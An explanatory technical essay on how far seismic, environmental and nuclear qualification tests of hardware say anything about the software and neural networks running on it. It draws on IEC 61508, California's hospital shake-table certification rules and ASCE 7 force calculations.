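# When physical testing of AI controllers and their hardware is evidence of how the software behaves

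## What physical qualification shows and how software fails

Physical qualification shows that equipment performs its function under stated physical conditions such as heat, vibration, earthquake or radiation. Suppose a manufacturer wants to qualify a computer that controls the cooling valves in an industrial plant. A neural network on the computer uses pressure and temperature readings to set how far each valve opens. The manufacturer bolts the computer to a shake table, a platform that moves in the pattern of an earthquake. Every board stays in its slot, the computer still works afterwards, and the laboratory issues a certificate. The plant's owner then asks whether this shows that the network is safe.

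The certificate is good evidence that the hardware would survive an earthquake of that strength, but almost no evidence of how the network would behave. Shaking can crack a solder joint or work a connector loose, but it cannot reveal that the network would shut a valve at some rare combination of pressure and temperature if that combination never came up during the test. Other physical tests do provide evidence about software, some of it strong. They differ from the shaking test in that a software defect could have made them fail.

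### Four routes from specimen to product

Engineers qualify equipment by type test, by analysis, by similarity and experience data, or by placing it in a class that a rule exempts. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* accepts versions of the first three: tests of an identical or similar item, experience with such items, and analysis backed by partial test data.

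In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) named testing as the principal means of qualification. In a type test, engineers test one or a few specimens and apply the result to every unit of the same design. The result carries over only if the test conditions are at least as severe as the real ones and the other units resemble the specimen in whatever matters for survival. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires margins for production variations and inaccurate instruments. It also requires the laboratory to age the specimen first, normally to its condition at the end of its installed life.

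Physical qualification is usually meant to support a claim about units that were not themselves tested. *Codes of practice guiding qualification of components in NPP* (Fülöp, 2013), written for a Finnish nuclear safety programme, summarises the 2004 seismic practice of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Under that practice, a tested component should not be used in the plant unless someone can prove that the test did not harm it. According to *Environmental testing* (2019), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), seismic qualification always involves some analysis, for example in choosing a representative sample.

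Copies of a program are identical bit for bit, unlike steel brackets made from the same drawing, which differ slightly. A result from the tested copy therefore applies to the product with little further justification. The doubt comes before that, over whether the test exercised the program at all.

Qualification by analysis uses a calculation instead of testing a specimen. The engineer starts from a response spectrum, a curve showing the peak acceleration that a given floor motion produces in simple oscillators of different natural frequencies. Equipment counts as rigid if its lowest natural frequency is above the range that the shaking amplifies. Flexible equipment needs a model of its vibrations, or a cruder, more conservative calculation that assumes the highest amplification on the curve. According to Fülöp, the IEEE practice advised against analysis alone for complex equipment, where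 the prediction may be inadequate. The conclusion is only as good as the model, and a model of a cabinet includes mass, stiffness and damping but not the program.

Similarity and experience data carry evidence over from comparable equipment that a laboratory has tested or that has come through real earthquakes. The 2004 practice asked for a reference class of at least 30 independent items that had performed well, or 15 with a 30% penalty on the loads. The accepted level of shaking is an average over the sites, weighted by the number of items at each:

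accepted level = (N₁ × A₁ + N₂ × A₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here N is the number of independent items at a site, and A is the acceleration they experienced at each frequency. If 20 items withstood 0.6 g and 10 withstood 0.9 g, the level for the class is 0.7 g. A new item qualifies if it has the features of the class, has none of the prohibited features, and faces no more than that level.

Items count as "independent" if they differ in physical characteristics, earthquake, location or orientation, but such items don't necessarily test software independently. Thirty cabinets in thirty buildings provide thirty trials of a bracket, but if they all hold the same program and received the same uneventful readings, they provide close to one trial of that program.

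An exemption class is a category of equipment that a rule frees from testing or outside review, for example because of its weight, its use or the consequences of its failure. California's rules for hospital equipment include exemptions as well as shake-table certificates. The US nuclear rule leaves out equipment in a "mild environment", one that never becomes significantly more severe than it is during normal operation. Exempting an item means judging it by its category, without observing the item itself. That can be reasonable for a solid block of metal, but it is no evidence about a program unless the people who defined the class had programs in mind.

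Standards bodies know about this gap. The current seismic standard, IEC/IEEE's *Nuclear facilities* (2020), excludes the design and modification of digital systems, including their verification and validation. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2026) covers the qualification of whole control platforms, which include the hardware, basic software and engineering tools on which a plant's functions later run. It names analysis, type testing and documented operating experience as the basic means of equipment and seismic qualification, and it takes its software requirements from separate standards. It also splits licensing into two steps, one for the platform and one for the particular plant's functions. The valve computer's network would most naturally fall under the second step, so it would still need to be examined even if the platform were fully qualified.

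### Random and systematic failure

Software is treated separately because it fails in a different way from a worn part. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sorts failures into two groups, and Morgan (2018) reproduces the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware, as when a capacitor dries out after nine years. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove it. For example, a program that divides by zero whenever two sensors agree exactly will do so on every unit, new or old.

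The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Morgan called the first definition incomplete and gave the example of stray radiation flipping a bit in memory. Nothing in the chip has degraded, but the flip occurs at random and engineers can assign it a rate. For practical purposes, it makes sense to treat the flip as a random hardware failure, since the physical disturbance sets the rate.

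Hardware also has systematic failures. A bracket designed too thin, for example, will be too thin in every unit. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, lists inadequate protection against humidity among the possible causes of a failed input card, along with errors in the specification and in the software. Physical qualification is largely a search for defects of this sort. The part of IEC 61508 that surveys techniques, reprinted in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), lists "functional testing under environmental conditions" under the avoidance of systematic failures. A vibration test can therefore find systematic failures, but only those caused by design errors that vibration can trigger.

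A systematic failure is especially troublesome where designers rely on redundancy. Suppose two channels each fail at random once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If both contain the same software defect, they fail on the same input, and the second channel gives no protection against this common-cause failure. Physical qualification also aims to avoid common-cause failures, and IAEA's *Equipment Qualification for Nuclear Installations* (2021), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, states this as a purpose. But the IAEA is concerned with causes that arise from service conditions, such as steam that reaches every cabinet at once. IEC/IEEE's *Nuclear facilities* (2016), the companion standard on general qualification, uses the phrase "environmentally induced". A defect in a shared program can make both channels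 fail without any such environmental cause.

IEC 61508 handles the two groups differently. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one numerical target for functions that act on rare demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
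|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 4 in continuous use, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. No laboratory can test a unit for that long, so engineers calculate its dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of its components. In their university teaching slides, *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand therefore tie the targets to random hardware failures.

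IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead requires measures during development to avoid and control such faults, based on industry experience and judgement. A developer who has met all the requirements may claim that the function meets its target. So a SIL 3 label on a programmable device combines a calculated number for the hardware with a judgement about how people wrote the software, even though it looks like a measured failure rate for the whole device.

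Software can have a failure rate, but only for a given set of operating conditions. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* grants that a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input, but the inputs may arrive at random. It therefore rejects some engineers' conclusion that statistics have no place in the study of software. If the valve computer goes wrong at one particular combination of readings, and the plant produces that combination about once in 10,000 hours, the computer fails about once in 10,000 hours, although nothing in the program is random. If the failure is dangerous, this rate is ten times the SIL 1 limit for continuous use. The same computer would have a different failure rate in a plant that runs hotter. Failure-free hours on the road or in the air are evidence about this kind of rate, so they also depend on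 the conditions in which the software ran.

### What a learned controller adds

A learned controller acquires its mapping from sensor readings to commands by fitting to data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its thousands or millions of numerical weights until its outputs are good on the training examples. With fixed weights, it is as deterministic as any other program, so the same readings and internal state produce the same command. Its failures are systematic, like those of other software.

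The development measures are difficult to apply to a neural network. For a conventional valve controller, a reviewer can compare the requirement that the valve open above a certain pressure with the lines of code that implement it. In a network, no line corresponds to that requirement, because the behaviour at a given pressure depends on all the weights together, which in turn depend on the training examples. If the training data included few cases of high pressure with low temperature, the network may behave badly in those conditions, and nobody would notice from reading the program.

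The definitions in IEC 61508 are broad enough to cover a neural network. Software includes data as well as programs and rules, and on a plain reading that data includes trained weights. Software is also defined as independent of the medium that holds it, so testing the medium does not test the software. The standard has a class for tools, such as compilers, whose output becomes part of the running code or its data, and a training program seems to belong in that class.

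Its techniques fit less well. The survey in the Indian reprint includes inspection of the specification, walk-throughs, coding standards and limited use of pointers. A developer can use all of these on the short program that multiplies the weights by the readings, but they hardly apply to the weights, which produce the decisions. A network could therefore shut the wrong valve even if its developer followed every coding rule.

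Retraining adds to the problem because it changes the behaviour but not the hardware. The valve computer's seismic certificate stays valid after new weights are installed, since its mass and stiffness have not changed. (Heat is a partial exception, as a larger network may draw more power and run hotter.) An inspector who compares part numbers and certificates would not detect the retraining. But evidence about the old network's decisions does not carry over so easily to the new one. The *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* chapter makes the same point about software in general, that changed software is a new item and a design change is not a repair in the reliability engineering sense.

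### When a pass is evidence

A pass supports the claim "there is no defect" only if a defect would have made a pass less likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, given a defect) / P(pass, given no defect)

Multiplying the odds of a defect before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, sound and defective units pass equally often, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a pass indicates that the unit is sound.

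Suppose the owner of the valve computer thinks there is a 10% chance that the network has a dangerous defect in its decisions, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the defect cannot affect the result of the shake test, a defective network passes as often as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After a pass, the odds are still 1 to 9 and the chance of a defect is still 10%.

Now the manufacturer runs a closed-loop test, in which the controller's commands change the system that produces its next inputs. The computer controls a simulated plant through a range of upsets. Suppose that this test would expose the defect 80% of the time and that a sound network always passes. A defective network then passes 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.2, and the odds fall to 1 to 45:

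P(defect, given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

The same arithmetic shows why the shake test is worth its cost. The figures below are illustrative. Each row starts from a 10% chance of a defect and assumes that sound units always pass.

| Suspected defect | Test | Chance that a defective unit passes | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting bracket too weak | Shake test | 5% | 0.6% |
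| Wrong decision at rare readings | Shake test | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong decision when vibration disturbs a sensor | Shake test with the network running | 95% | 9.5% |
| Wrong decision at rare readings | Closed-loop test | 20% | 2.2% |

One afternoon on the table can nearly settle the question of the bracket and leave the question of the network where it was.

The 80% is the weakest part of the calculation. Someone has to estimate it, perhaps by planting known defects and counting how many the test catches, and planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. The figure also combines many kinds of defect. A test might catch almost every error in ordinary operation but none that appears only during a power failure. The remaining 2.2% would then come almost entirely from power-failure errors, which the test did not cover.

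A second pass adds evidence only if the second test puts the controller in new situations. A deterministic controller that passed once will pass again on the same inputs, so running the identical test a hundred times leaves the figure at 2.2%. If a second test had its own 80% chance of exposing the defect, passing both would lower the figure to about 0.4%.

### Five questions to ask of a test

For most real tests nobody knows the likelihood ratio. Five questions usually show whether it was anywhere below 1.

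1. Was the software running? According to Fülöp, the IEEE practice let laboratories shake some components while these were not operating and prove their operation separately. A computer that sits on the table with its power off, or that runs only a self-test, passes whatever its network would have decided.

2. Which version was it? The answer has to identify the weights as well as the program. If the manufacturer has retrained the network since the test, the result describes a predecessor.

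3. On which inputs did it run? What matters is how much of the operating domain, the range of conditions and inputs in which the controller is meant to work, the test covered. An hour of constant readings is close to a single input.

4. Did its commands feed back into those inputs? A network may open a valve slightly too far, see the pressure drop, close the valve too hard and set up a growing oscillation. A recording of old readings cannot reproduce this, because the readings stay the same whatever the network commands.

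5. What counted as a pass? An older IEC seismic guide that Fülöp also reviewed distinguishes equipment that never malfunctions from equipment that malfunctions during the shaking and then recovers, and from equipment that needs a reset or adjustment but no repair. A valve computer could send wrong commands for the whole length of an earthquake and still earn the middle grade. If the laboratory checked only that the computer came back to life, it would not even have a record of the commands.

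## Hospital equipment in California: shake-table certificates, analysis and exemptions

Hospitals need working equipment to treat the injured after a strong earthquake, so California makes manufacturers show that certain equipment will still function, through a procedure called special seismic certification. The rules come from ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings, and from the California Building Code, which adopts ASCE 7 and is stricter in places. The Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI), the state agency that reviews hospital construction, describes the procedure in detail in *Special Seismic Certification Preapproval Program (OSP)* (2022), a policy notice usually called PIN 55. Under its voluntary preapproval scheme, HCAI approves a product once, and hospitals can then use it in many projects.

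The certificates concern hardware, and HCAI considers a product the same after a software change. That is reasonable given the certificates' purpose, but a hospital that buys AI equipment needs to know it.

### Which equipment has to work afterwards

ASCE 7 assigns each piece of equipment an importance factor, Ip, of either 1.0 or 1.5. WBDG's *Seismic Design Guide for Architectural, Mechanical, and Electrical Components*, a US military guide to the 2022 edition (ASCE 7-22), lists the cases for 1.5, which include equipment that must function for life safety after an earthquake, equipment that holds dangerous amounts of hazardous substances, and equipment that an essential facility needs to keep operating. Equipment with a factor of 1.5 needs special certification, except in places and buildings with a low seismic classification.

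California also has a list for hospital equipment, with 23 entries in the 2019 code, including emergency power, transformers, chillers, smoke-control fans, medical gas systems and motorised operating tables. The two entries most likely to cover AI hardware are imaging equipment for diagnosing emergency and trauma patients, and internal communication servers, routers and switches whose failure could impair the hospital's continued operation. The hospital needs at least one certified imaging machine for emergency and trauma patients.

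The permitted evidence depends on whether the equipment is active, meaning that it has moving parts, electrical parts such as relays, or other internal parts that are sensitive to earthquakes and critical to its function. ASCE 7 limits certification by analysis to non-active components, such as a plain steel tank. For active or energised equipment, the 2016 edition (ASCE 7-16) accepted a shake-table test, experience data from past earthquakes, or a comparison showing that the item is inherently rugged. California accepts only the shake-table test. A computer is energised, so manufacturers cannot certify one for a California hospital by analysis.

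### On the shake table

The usual test procedure is AC156, from ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES), a subsidiary of the body that publishes the model building code. ICC-ES's *Proposed Revisions to the Acceptance Criteria for Seismic Certification by Shake-Table Testing* (2024) adapts AC156 to ASCE 7-22 and keeps the basic test sequence.

The manufacturer first describes the unit, lists the functions the laboratory will check, and explains why the chosen specimen is the weakest version in the product range. The laboratory inspects the unit for shipping damage and tests the listed functions. It then bolts the unit to the table as an installer would bolt it to a floor or wall, with the smallest bolts the manufacturer recommends. A gentle sweep from 1.3 to 33.3 Hz shows where the unit resonates.

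The strength of the main test comes from the required response spectrum, the curve of peak accelerations that the table's motion has to match or exceed. Piland (2025), in *2025 CBC Changes to HCAI Preapprovals*, a presentation by a senior structural engineer at HCAI, gives the new horizontal values as:

flexible equipment = SDS × (Hf / Rμ), up to a limit of 1.6 × SDS

rigid equipment = 0.4 × SDS × (Hf / Rμ)

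SDS is the design acceleration at the site for short periods of vibration. Hf is how much the building amplifies the motion with height, and Rμ is how much the building reduces it by yielding. At ground level both are 1. At roof level, if nothing is known about the building, engineers use 3.5 and 1.3, which makes Hf/Rμ 2.69. Where SDS is 1.0 g, the acceleration for a ground-floor unit is 1.0 g in the flexible range and 0.4 g in the rigid range. For a roof unit, the values are 1.6 g and 1.08 g.

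The table then moves randomly for about 30 seconds, with at least 20 seconds of strong motion. Afterwards the laboratory examines the unit and repeats the function tests. The importance factor, Ip, affects only the criteria for passing, not the shaking. If Ip is 1.5, the results must be equivalent to those from before the shaking, although minor repairs such as replacing a bulb are allowed. If Ip is 1.0, the unit passes if its anchorage and frame hold and it does not endanger anyone by collapsing or shedding a major part.

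According to HCAI, shake-table testing has revealed deficiencies in almost every category of equipment, and manufacturers have to build the resulting fixes into the units they sell. Because weak hardware designs do fail the test, a pass is evidence about the design.

A shake-table test is much less informative about a neural network than about the hardware it runs on. Watkins (2025), in a brief for the engineering firm SGH, notes that equipment usually has to operate only after the test, not during it, with nuclear facilities among the exceptions. The network may therefore be off while the table moves. When the laboratory does run the network, it compares the results from before and after the shaking to detect damage, such as a loose connector. A network that overlooks a certain kind of bone fracture will overlook it both times, so the results will be equivalent and the unit will pass. The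 test would expose such a defect only if the manufacturer's list of test cases included one that the network gets wrong, along with the right answer.

A hospital may also find it hard to learn what the laboratory checked, because HCAI requires the test report for its review but does not post it. HCAI does post model numbers, sizes, weights, a photograph of the setup, resonant frequencies and a statement that the units kept working.

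### Two specimens and six years

For a product line with a similar structure, California requires tests of at least two units, normally the largest and a small one. The approval can then cover the sizes in between, because strength, stiffness and weight change fairly predictably with size if the materials, the manufacturers of the parts and the general layout stay the same. The product's manufacturer has to certify that these stay the same.

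There is no similar reason to interpolate between neural networks. If a small network and a large one both handle a test image correctly, a medium-sized network trained on the same data may still get it wrong. Testing two cabinets that bracket a range therefore does not show how the programs in the cabinets between them will behave.

One specimen is enough if the manufacturer certifies a single product with no variations and its production process is certified to ISO 9001, a common quality management standard.

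A preapproval lasts six years. It becomes void earlier if the manufacturer materially alters the design, construction or quality control, or if a change in strength, stiffness, size, weight, materials, support, orientation or manufacturer means the product is no longer equivalent to the approved one. HCAI still lets a project use equipment whose preapproval has expired if the ground motion at the site is within the expired preapproval's limits and the equipment meets the current code. Watkins counted more than 400 preapprovals that had expired or would expire by the end of 2025.

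On site, a special inspector checks that the label, anchorage and mounting match the certificate, which doesn't require switching the equipment on.

### What a calculation gives for a server rack

Engineers still calculate a seismic force for equipment that has passed a shake test, because HCAI's preapproval doesn't certify the supports and attachments. The formula in ASCE 7-22 is:

Fp = 0.4 × SDS × Ip × Wp × (Hf / Rμ) × (CAR / Rpo)

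Fp is the sideways design force, applied at the centre of gravity, and Wp is the operating weight. CAR represents how much the equipment's own flexibility amplifies the motion, and Rpo represents the equipment's reserve of strength. Fp must be at least 0.3 × SDS × Ip × Wp and need not exceed 1.6 × SDS × Ip × Wp.

Suppose a rack full of AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, weighs 3,000 lb, and SDS at the site is 1.0 g. Piland suggests that the coefficients for flexible equipment on raised supports may apply to computer racks. These are a CAR of 2.2 at ground level and 2.8 above it, with an Rpo of 1.5. On the ground floor of a hospital that needs the rack to keep operating:

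Fp = 0.4 × 1.0 × 1.5 × 3,000 × (1 / 1) × (2.2 / 1.5) = 2,640 lb

On higher floors the building amplifies the motion. The table uses the default values for an unknown building.

| Position of the rack | Needed by the hospital (Ip = 1.5) | Ordinary use (Ip = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground floor | 2,640 lb | 1,760 lb |
| Half the height of the building | 5,820 lb | 3,880 lb |
| Roof level | 7,200 lb | 4,800 lb |

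At roof level the formula would give about 9,050 lb for the hospital rack, so the upper limit of 7,200 lb applies. If the rack and its supports were stiff enough to count as rigid, CAR would be 1.0 and the roof-level force would be about 3,230 lb, less than half as much.

The engineer uses the force to choose bolts. Suppose the ground-floor rack has its centre of gravity 3.5 ft above the floor and two rows of bolts 2 ft apart. The force tips the rack with a moment of 2,640 × 3.5 = 9,240 ft-lb, and the rack's weight resists with 3,000 × 1 = 3,000 ft-lb. That leaves 6,240 ft-lb. Dividing by the 2 ft between the rows gives the force that the bolts on the lifting side must hold down, 3,120 lb. Vertical shaking and the code's safety factors raise that figure.

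This calculation does not cover whether the equipment will work after an earthquake. Two racks of the same weight and stiffness get the same bolts, even if one is switched off and the other runs a network that the hospital relies on. An importance factor of 1.5 means that equipment tested on a shake table has to work afterwards, but in the formula it only increases the force by 50%. Stronger bolts make the rack more likely to stay upright, and therefore more likely to work, but the engineer has not calculated whether it will.

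### What the 2025 code changed

The 2022 version of PIN 55 is based on the 2019 California code and ASCE 7-16. The 2025 code moves to ASCE 7-22. The California Building Standards Commission's *Commission Action Matrix* (2025) for the hospital agency's structural amendments is marked approved on 26 February 2025. ICC's *2025 California Building Code Part 2 Vol 2 Errata* (2026) took effect in January 2026.

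The largest change is to the force formula. ASCE 7-16 multiplied the force by 1 + 2z/h, where z is the height of the equipment in the building and h is the height of the roof. This factor tripled the force at roof level in every building. ASCE 7-22 replaces it with the ratio Hf / Rμ, which depends on the building's type of frame and period of vibration and is 2.69 by default at roof level. The new edition also replaces the coefficients for the equipment itself and adds separate coefficients for supports more than 24 inches tall.

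The shake test hardly changed. Piland compared the old and new spectra at the code's upper limits and found one difference, a drop from 2.40 g to 2.15 g for rigid equipment above ground level. HCAI therefore still accepts existing shake tests, and any unexpired preapproval is valid on projects under the 2025 code. Active equipment still needs a test. Piland still referred manufacturers to PIN 55 for the other submittal requirements, and none of the changes he presented concerned software.

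The State of California (2024) cites the exemptions under a new section number in its proposed text, 1705A.14.3.1 instead of 1705A.13.3.1. OSHPD (2024), now called HCAI, described this as a corrected section reference. The limits discussed next come from the 2019 code, so a designer should check each figure against the current text.

### Exemptions and their mechanical reasons

PIN 55 reproduces twelve exemptions from special seismic certification without giving reasons. For most of them, the reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct and involve mechanics or how much the hospital depends on the item.

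The first exemption covers equipment weighing up to 50 lb that is supported directly on the building's structure, or mounted on the surface of other equipment that needs no certificate. Seismic force is proportional to weight. Even at the upper limit of the formula, with SDS at 1.0 g and Ip at 1.5, the sideways force on a 50 lb box is only 120 lb, which a few ordinary anchors can hold.

Anonymous Member (2025), in *How to declare conformity acc. to ASCE/SEI 7 in case of exemption*, asked on an American Society of Civil Engineers forum whether a device below ASCE 7's 20 lb limit conforms simply by being exempt. The structural engineer Ronald Hamburger replied that the wording is unclear, but that the exemption is meant for anchorage and bracing, which keep things from falling on people. In his view, a customer who cares about function will probably still need a shake test. California's 50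 lb exemption goes further and removes the requirement for certification itself, so a 45 lb device in a hospital may have no evidence that it will still work after an earthquake.

Mobile equipment is also exempt. A cart on wheels has no fixed mounting to reproduce on a shake table, and it can roll when the floor moves, so less force reaches it. Staff can also fetch another cart if one is damaged. Temporary equipment is exempt because it is unlikely to be there during an earthquake. ASCE 7-22 sets its own limit for temporary components at 180 days, about one-fortieth of a 20-year service life.

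The exemption for equipment used only in clinical trials has no obvious mechanical basis. Presumably the hospital doesn't depend on such equipment for ordinary care, so losing it would not reduce the care available after an earthquake. Trial equipment is also likely to run the least proven software, but a shake test would not have examined that software.

A more limited exemption covers some small parts inside certified equipment, including electric motors, certain pumps, and certified subcomponents of up to 10 lb. The laboratory has to shake them as part of the whole unit, but the manufacturer may later substitute a similar part without a new test. The substitute must have an equivalent function, attach at the same point, have supports of equivalent strength and stiffness, and be made under an ISO 9001 production process. Its mass, dimensions and centre of gravity may differ from the original's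 by no more than 10%.

Many computing modules weigh less than 10 lb. A manufacturer could therefore replace the accelerator in a certified scanner with a newer model of nearly the same weight. This is mechanically reasonable, because a change of a few ounces barely affects how the scanner vibrates. But the network may need conversion to run on the new chip, perhaps with less precise arithmetic, which could change its answers. "Equivalent function" is the only condition that might cover this, and in a seismic rule most engineers would probably consider it met when one computing module replaces another.

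A device's weight, whether it has wheels and how long it stays in place are sensible guides to how dangerous it is in an earthquake, but they have almost no connection with how dangerous a wrong decision by its software would be. A 4 lb computer can run software that silences alarms across a whole ward, so a hospital should not take the exemption as a judgement that the device is low-risk.

### Software, colour and branding

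HCAI addresses software in its rule on test specimens. A manufacturer may test one unit instead of two if it certifies a single product. Two versions still count as one product even if they differ in "software, color, branding" or exempt components, as long as their other components, supports and attachments are the same. Two scanners that run different software can therefore share one shake test.

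The seismic claim still holds after a software update, because a new program, like new weights in the valve computer, changes neither mass nor stiffness. Requiring a new shake test for every update would be expensive and provide almost no new information. It might also discourage manufacturers from correcting known errors.

One exception is software that controls motors, brakes or fans, since a new version might leave a heavy scanner arm free to swing where the old one locked it. Another is software that takes the shaking as an input, as in the learned dampers discussed later. A less obvious exception is an update that relies on hardware the function tests did not cover. Suppose a scanner goes through certification with an accelerator card installed but unused. The shaking loosens the card, and nobody notices because none of the listed functions needs it. A later update adds a neural network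 that runs on the card. The scanner now depends on a part that no one checked after the shaking, even though the update changed no hardware.

A retrained model counts as a software change, so the certificate remains valid and the label stays on the machine. HCAI does ask for retesting when a material change of design affects functionality after an earthquake. New weights can certainly affect functionality, but applying this condition to them is hard to defend, because HCAI addresses software explicitly and nearly all the other grounds for voiding an approval are physical.

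So the hardware should still be able to run the retrained model after the earthquake, but the manufacturer has to check the model's accuracy again on patient data.

### A scanner with a neural network

An emergency department might have a CT scanner with a neural network that flags possible bleeding in the brain. If this is the scanner the hospital relies on for trauma patients, it needs certification. The laboratory might scan a phantom, a test object with known structures, before and after the shaking and compare the images. A match would be strong evidence that the X-ray tube, detector, moving table and image computer all still worked after the shaking.

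The network may have played no part in this, because a phantom made for checking image quality contains no bleeding to flag. HCAI also allows manufacturers to certify structurally separate components independently, so the laboratory may have shaken the scanner and its computer cabinet in different tests. If so, perhaps nobody ran the whole chain from detector to network to screen after the shaking.

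The earthquake may also change the network's inputs. Patients arrive covered in dust, with metal splints and several injuries at once, and staff position them in a hurry. The hospital bought a certified scanner to use after an earthquake, but the network could perform badly then if its training data contained few such scans, even though every part of the machine works.

### A wall-mounted computer under 50 lb

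A 30 lb computer screwed directly to a ward wall might run a network that uses data from patients' monitors to select which alarms to send to nurses. California requires no seismic certificate for this computer, so the hospital may have no shake-table evidence about its hardware or software.

The screws still matter because the computer exceeds ASCE 7-22's 20 lb limit. The standard's 400 lb exemption applies only to items with an importance factor (Ip) of 1.0 and a centre of mass no more than 4 ft above the floor. If the computer hangs higher, an engineer has to design its attachment. With an Ip of 1.5 and the same site values as for the rack, the force is at most 72 lb.

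If the installer screws the same computer to the certified CT scanner instead, the 50 lb exemption no longer applies, because the scanner needs a certificate. The computer is also too heavy for the 10 lb subcomponent exemption, so it would need shake-table evidence. A seismic rule can reasonably treat the two cases differently because the mechanical situation is different, even though the network makes the same decisions in both places.

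To get evidence about the alarms, a hospital would have to replay recorded monitor data, including data from disconnected sensors and power interruptions, and count the alarms that the network wrongly held back. It could do this without a shake table, on any computer that reproduces the network's calculation.

### An accelerator rack in a hospital and in a data centre

The 3,000 lb rack is far above every weight exemption. If it carries internal communications that a hospital needs to keep operating, it is on California's list and needs a shake test. A rack that only analyses images is harder to classify, since "communication servers" does not obviously describe it. Under ASCE 7, if the hospital needs the rack for continued operation, Ip is 1.5 and the rack has to work after the test.

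In an ordinary data centre, Ip is 1.0 and the rack needs no special certification. An engineer designs the ground-floor anchorage for 1,760 lb, compared with 2,640 lb for the hospital rack. If the owner has the rack shake-tested anyway, it can pass even if every server has failed, as long as the rack stays anchored and no major part falls off.

The same network, with the same weights, could run on both racks and would make the same errors in both buildings. The hospital's certificate would affect only the chance that the hardware is available after the earthquake. That chance can also change if the hospital moves its image analysis to a rented rack in the data centre, where the hardware only had to stay standing. ASCE 7 extends the higher importance factor to equipment outside an essential building that has a permanent mechanical or electrical connection to it, but a rented data link would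 probably not count as one.

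## Nuclear safety computers: type tests with the software running

A reactor protection system shuts a nuclear reactor down when a measurement passes a safe limit. In a common arrangement, four channels each read their own sensors for pressure, temperature and other quantities, and each can independently signal that the reactor should shut down, or "trip". The reactor trips if at least two channels send this signal. Older systems compare the readings with the limits in analogue circuits. Many newer ones use computers, and nuclear guidance calls for those computers to run software during the type test.

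Because the software is running, this test is better evidence about it than a Californian shake-table certificate. A program that hangs in the heat or mishandles a lost message can fail. The test is still poor evidence that the program would trip the reactor in the right situations, since the laboratory tries only a few of them. Nuclear rules rely mainly on software verification for that, and most of the evidence about a neural network would have to come from verification too.

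### Harsh and mild environments

Engineers first look at where the equipment will sit. The NRC's 2001 draft report *Application of Microprocessor-Based Equipment in Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the definitions of harsh and mild environments from the US standard of the time. A harsh environment results from a design basis accident, which is an accident that the plant's designers have to assume will happen. If a pipe carrying reactor coolant breaks, for example, nearby sensors and cables have to work in hot, radioactive steam. In a mild environment, an earthquake is the only significant design basis event.

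Protection computers usually sit in or near the control room, where the environment is mild. *Technical Basis for Environmental Qualification of Microprocessor-Based Safety-Related Equipment* (Korsah, Hassan and colleagues, 1998), a study by three US national laboratories for the NRC, gives the temperature in such a room as normally 16 to 27 °C and never above 49 °C, even in an accident. Humidity stays below 95%, and the radiation dose over 40 years is less than 400 rad. According to the NRC draft, some commercial chips fail at about 1,000 rad, which is still about 2.5 times that maximum.

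The federal rule doesn't cover rooms with mild environments, but a computer there can still overheat if the air conditioning fails, and the same heat reaches every channel. The NRC therefore has a separate guide for safety computers in these rooms.

### From the oven to the shake table

According to the IAEA, the test sequence should bring the specimen to the worst condition it could reach in service before the laboratory simulates an accident. The laboratory therefore ages the specimen, then shakes it, and then exposes it to accident conditions if it is meant for a harsh environment.

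To simulate years of warmth in a few weeks, laboratories use the Arrhenius model, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_service − 1 / T_test)]

E is the activation energy of the material, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a circuit-board material has an activation energy of 0.8 eV and will operate at 40 °C. In an oven at 90 °C it ages about 59 times as fast, so 62 days in the oven simulate ten years of aging in the plant. The test temperature has to stay below the point where different reactions begin.

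Ageing equipment in an oven degrades its seals, capacitors and insulation, but not its software. For equipment used in a mild environment, the IAEA considers ageing necessary before a seismic test only if the equipment has significant ageing mechanisms.

The seismic test follows IEC/IEEE 60980-344, the current international standard. As in California, the shake table's motion has to match or exceed a required response spectrum. Laboratories typically simulate five weaker earthquakes before the strongest one the plant has to withstand, because the equipment may already have been through smaller ones by then. The IAEA recommends mounting the specimen as it will be mounted in the plant and, where appropriate, energising it and applying its normal electrical and mechanical loads.

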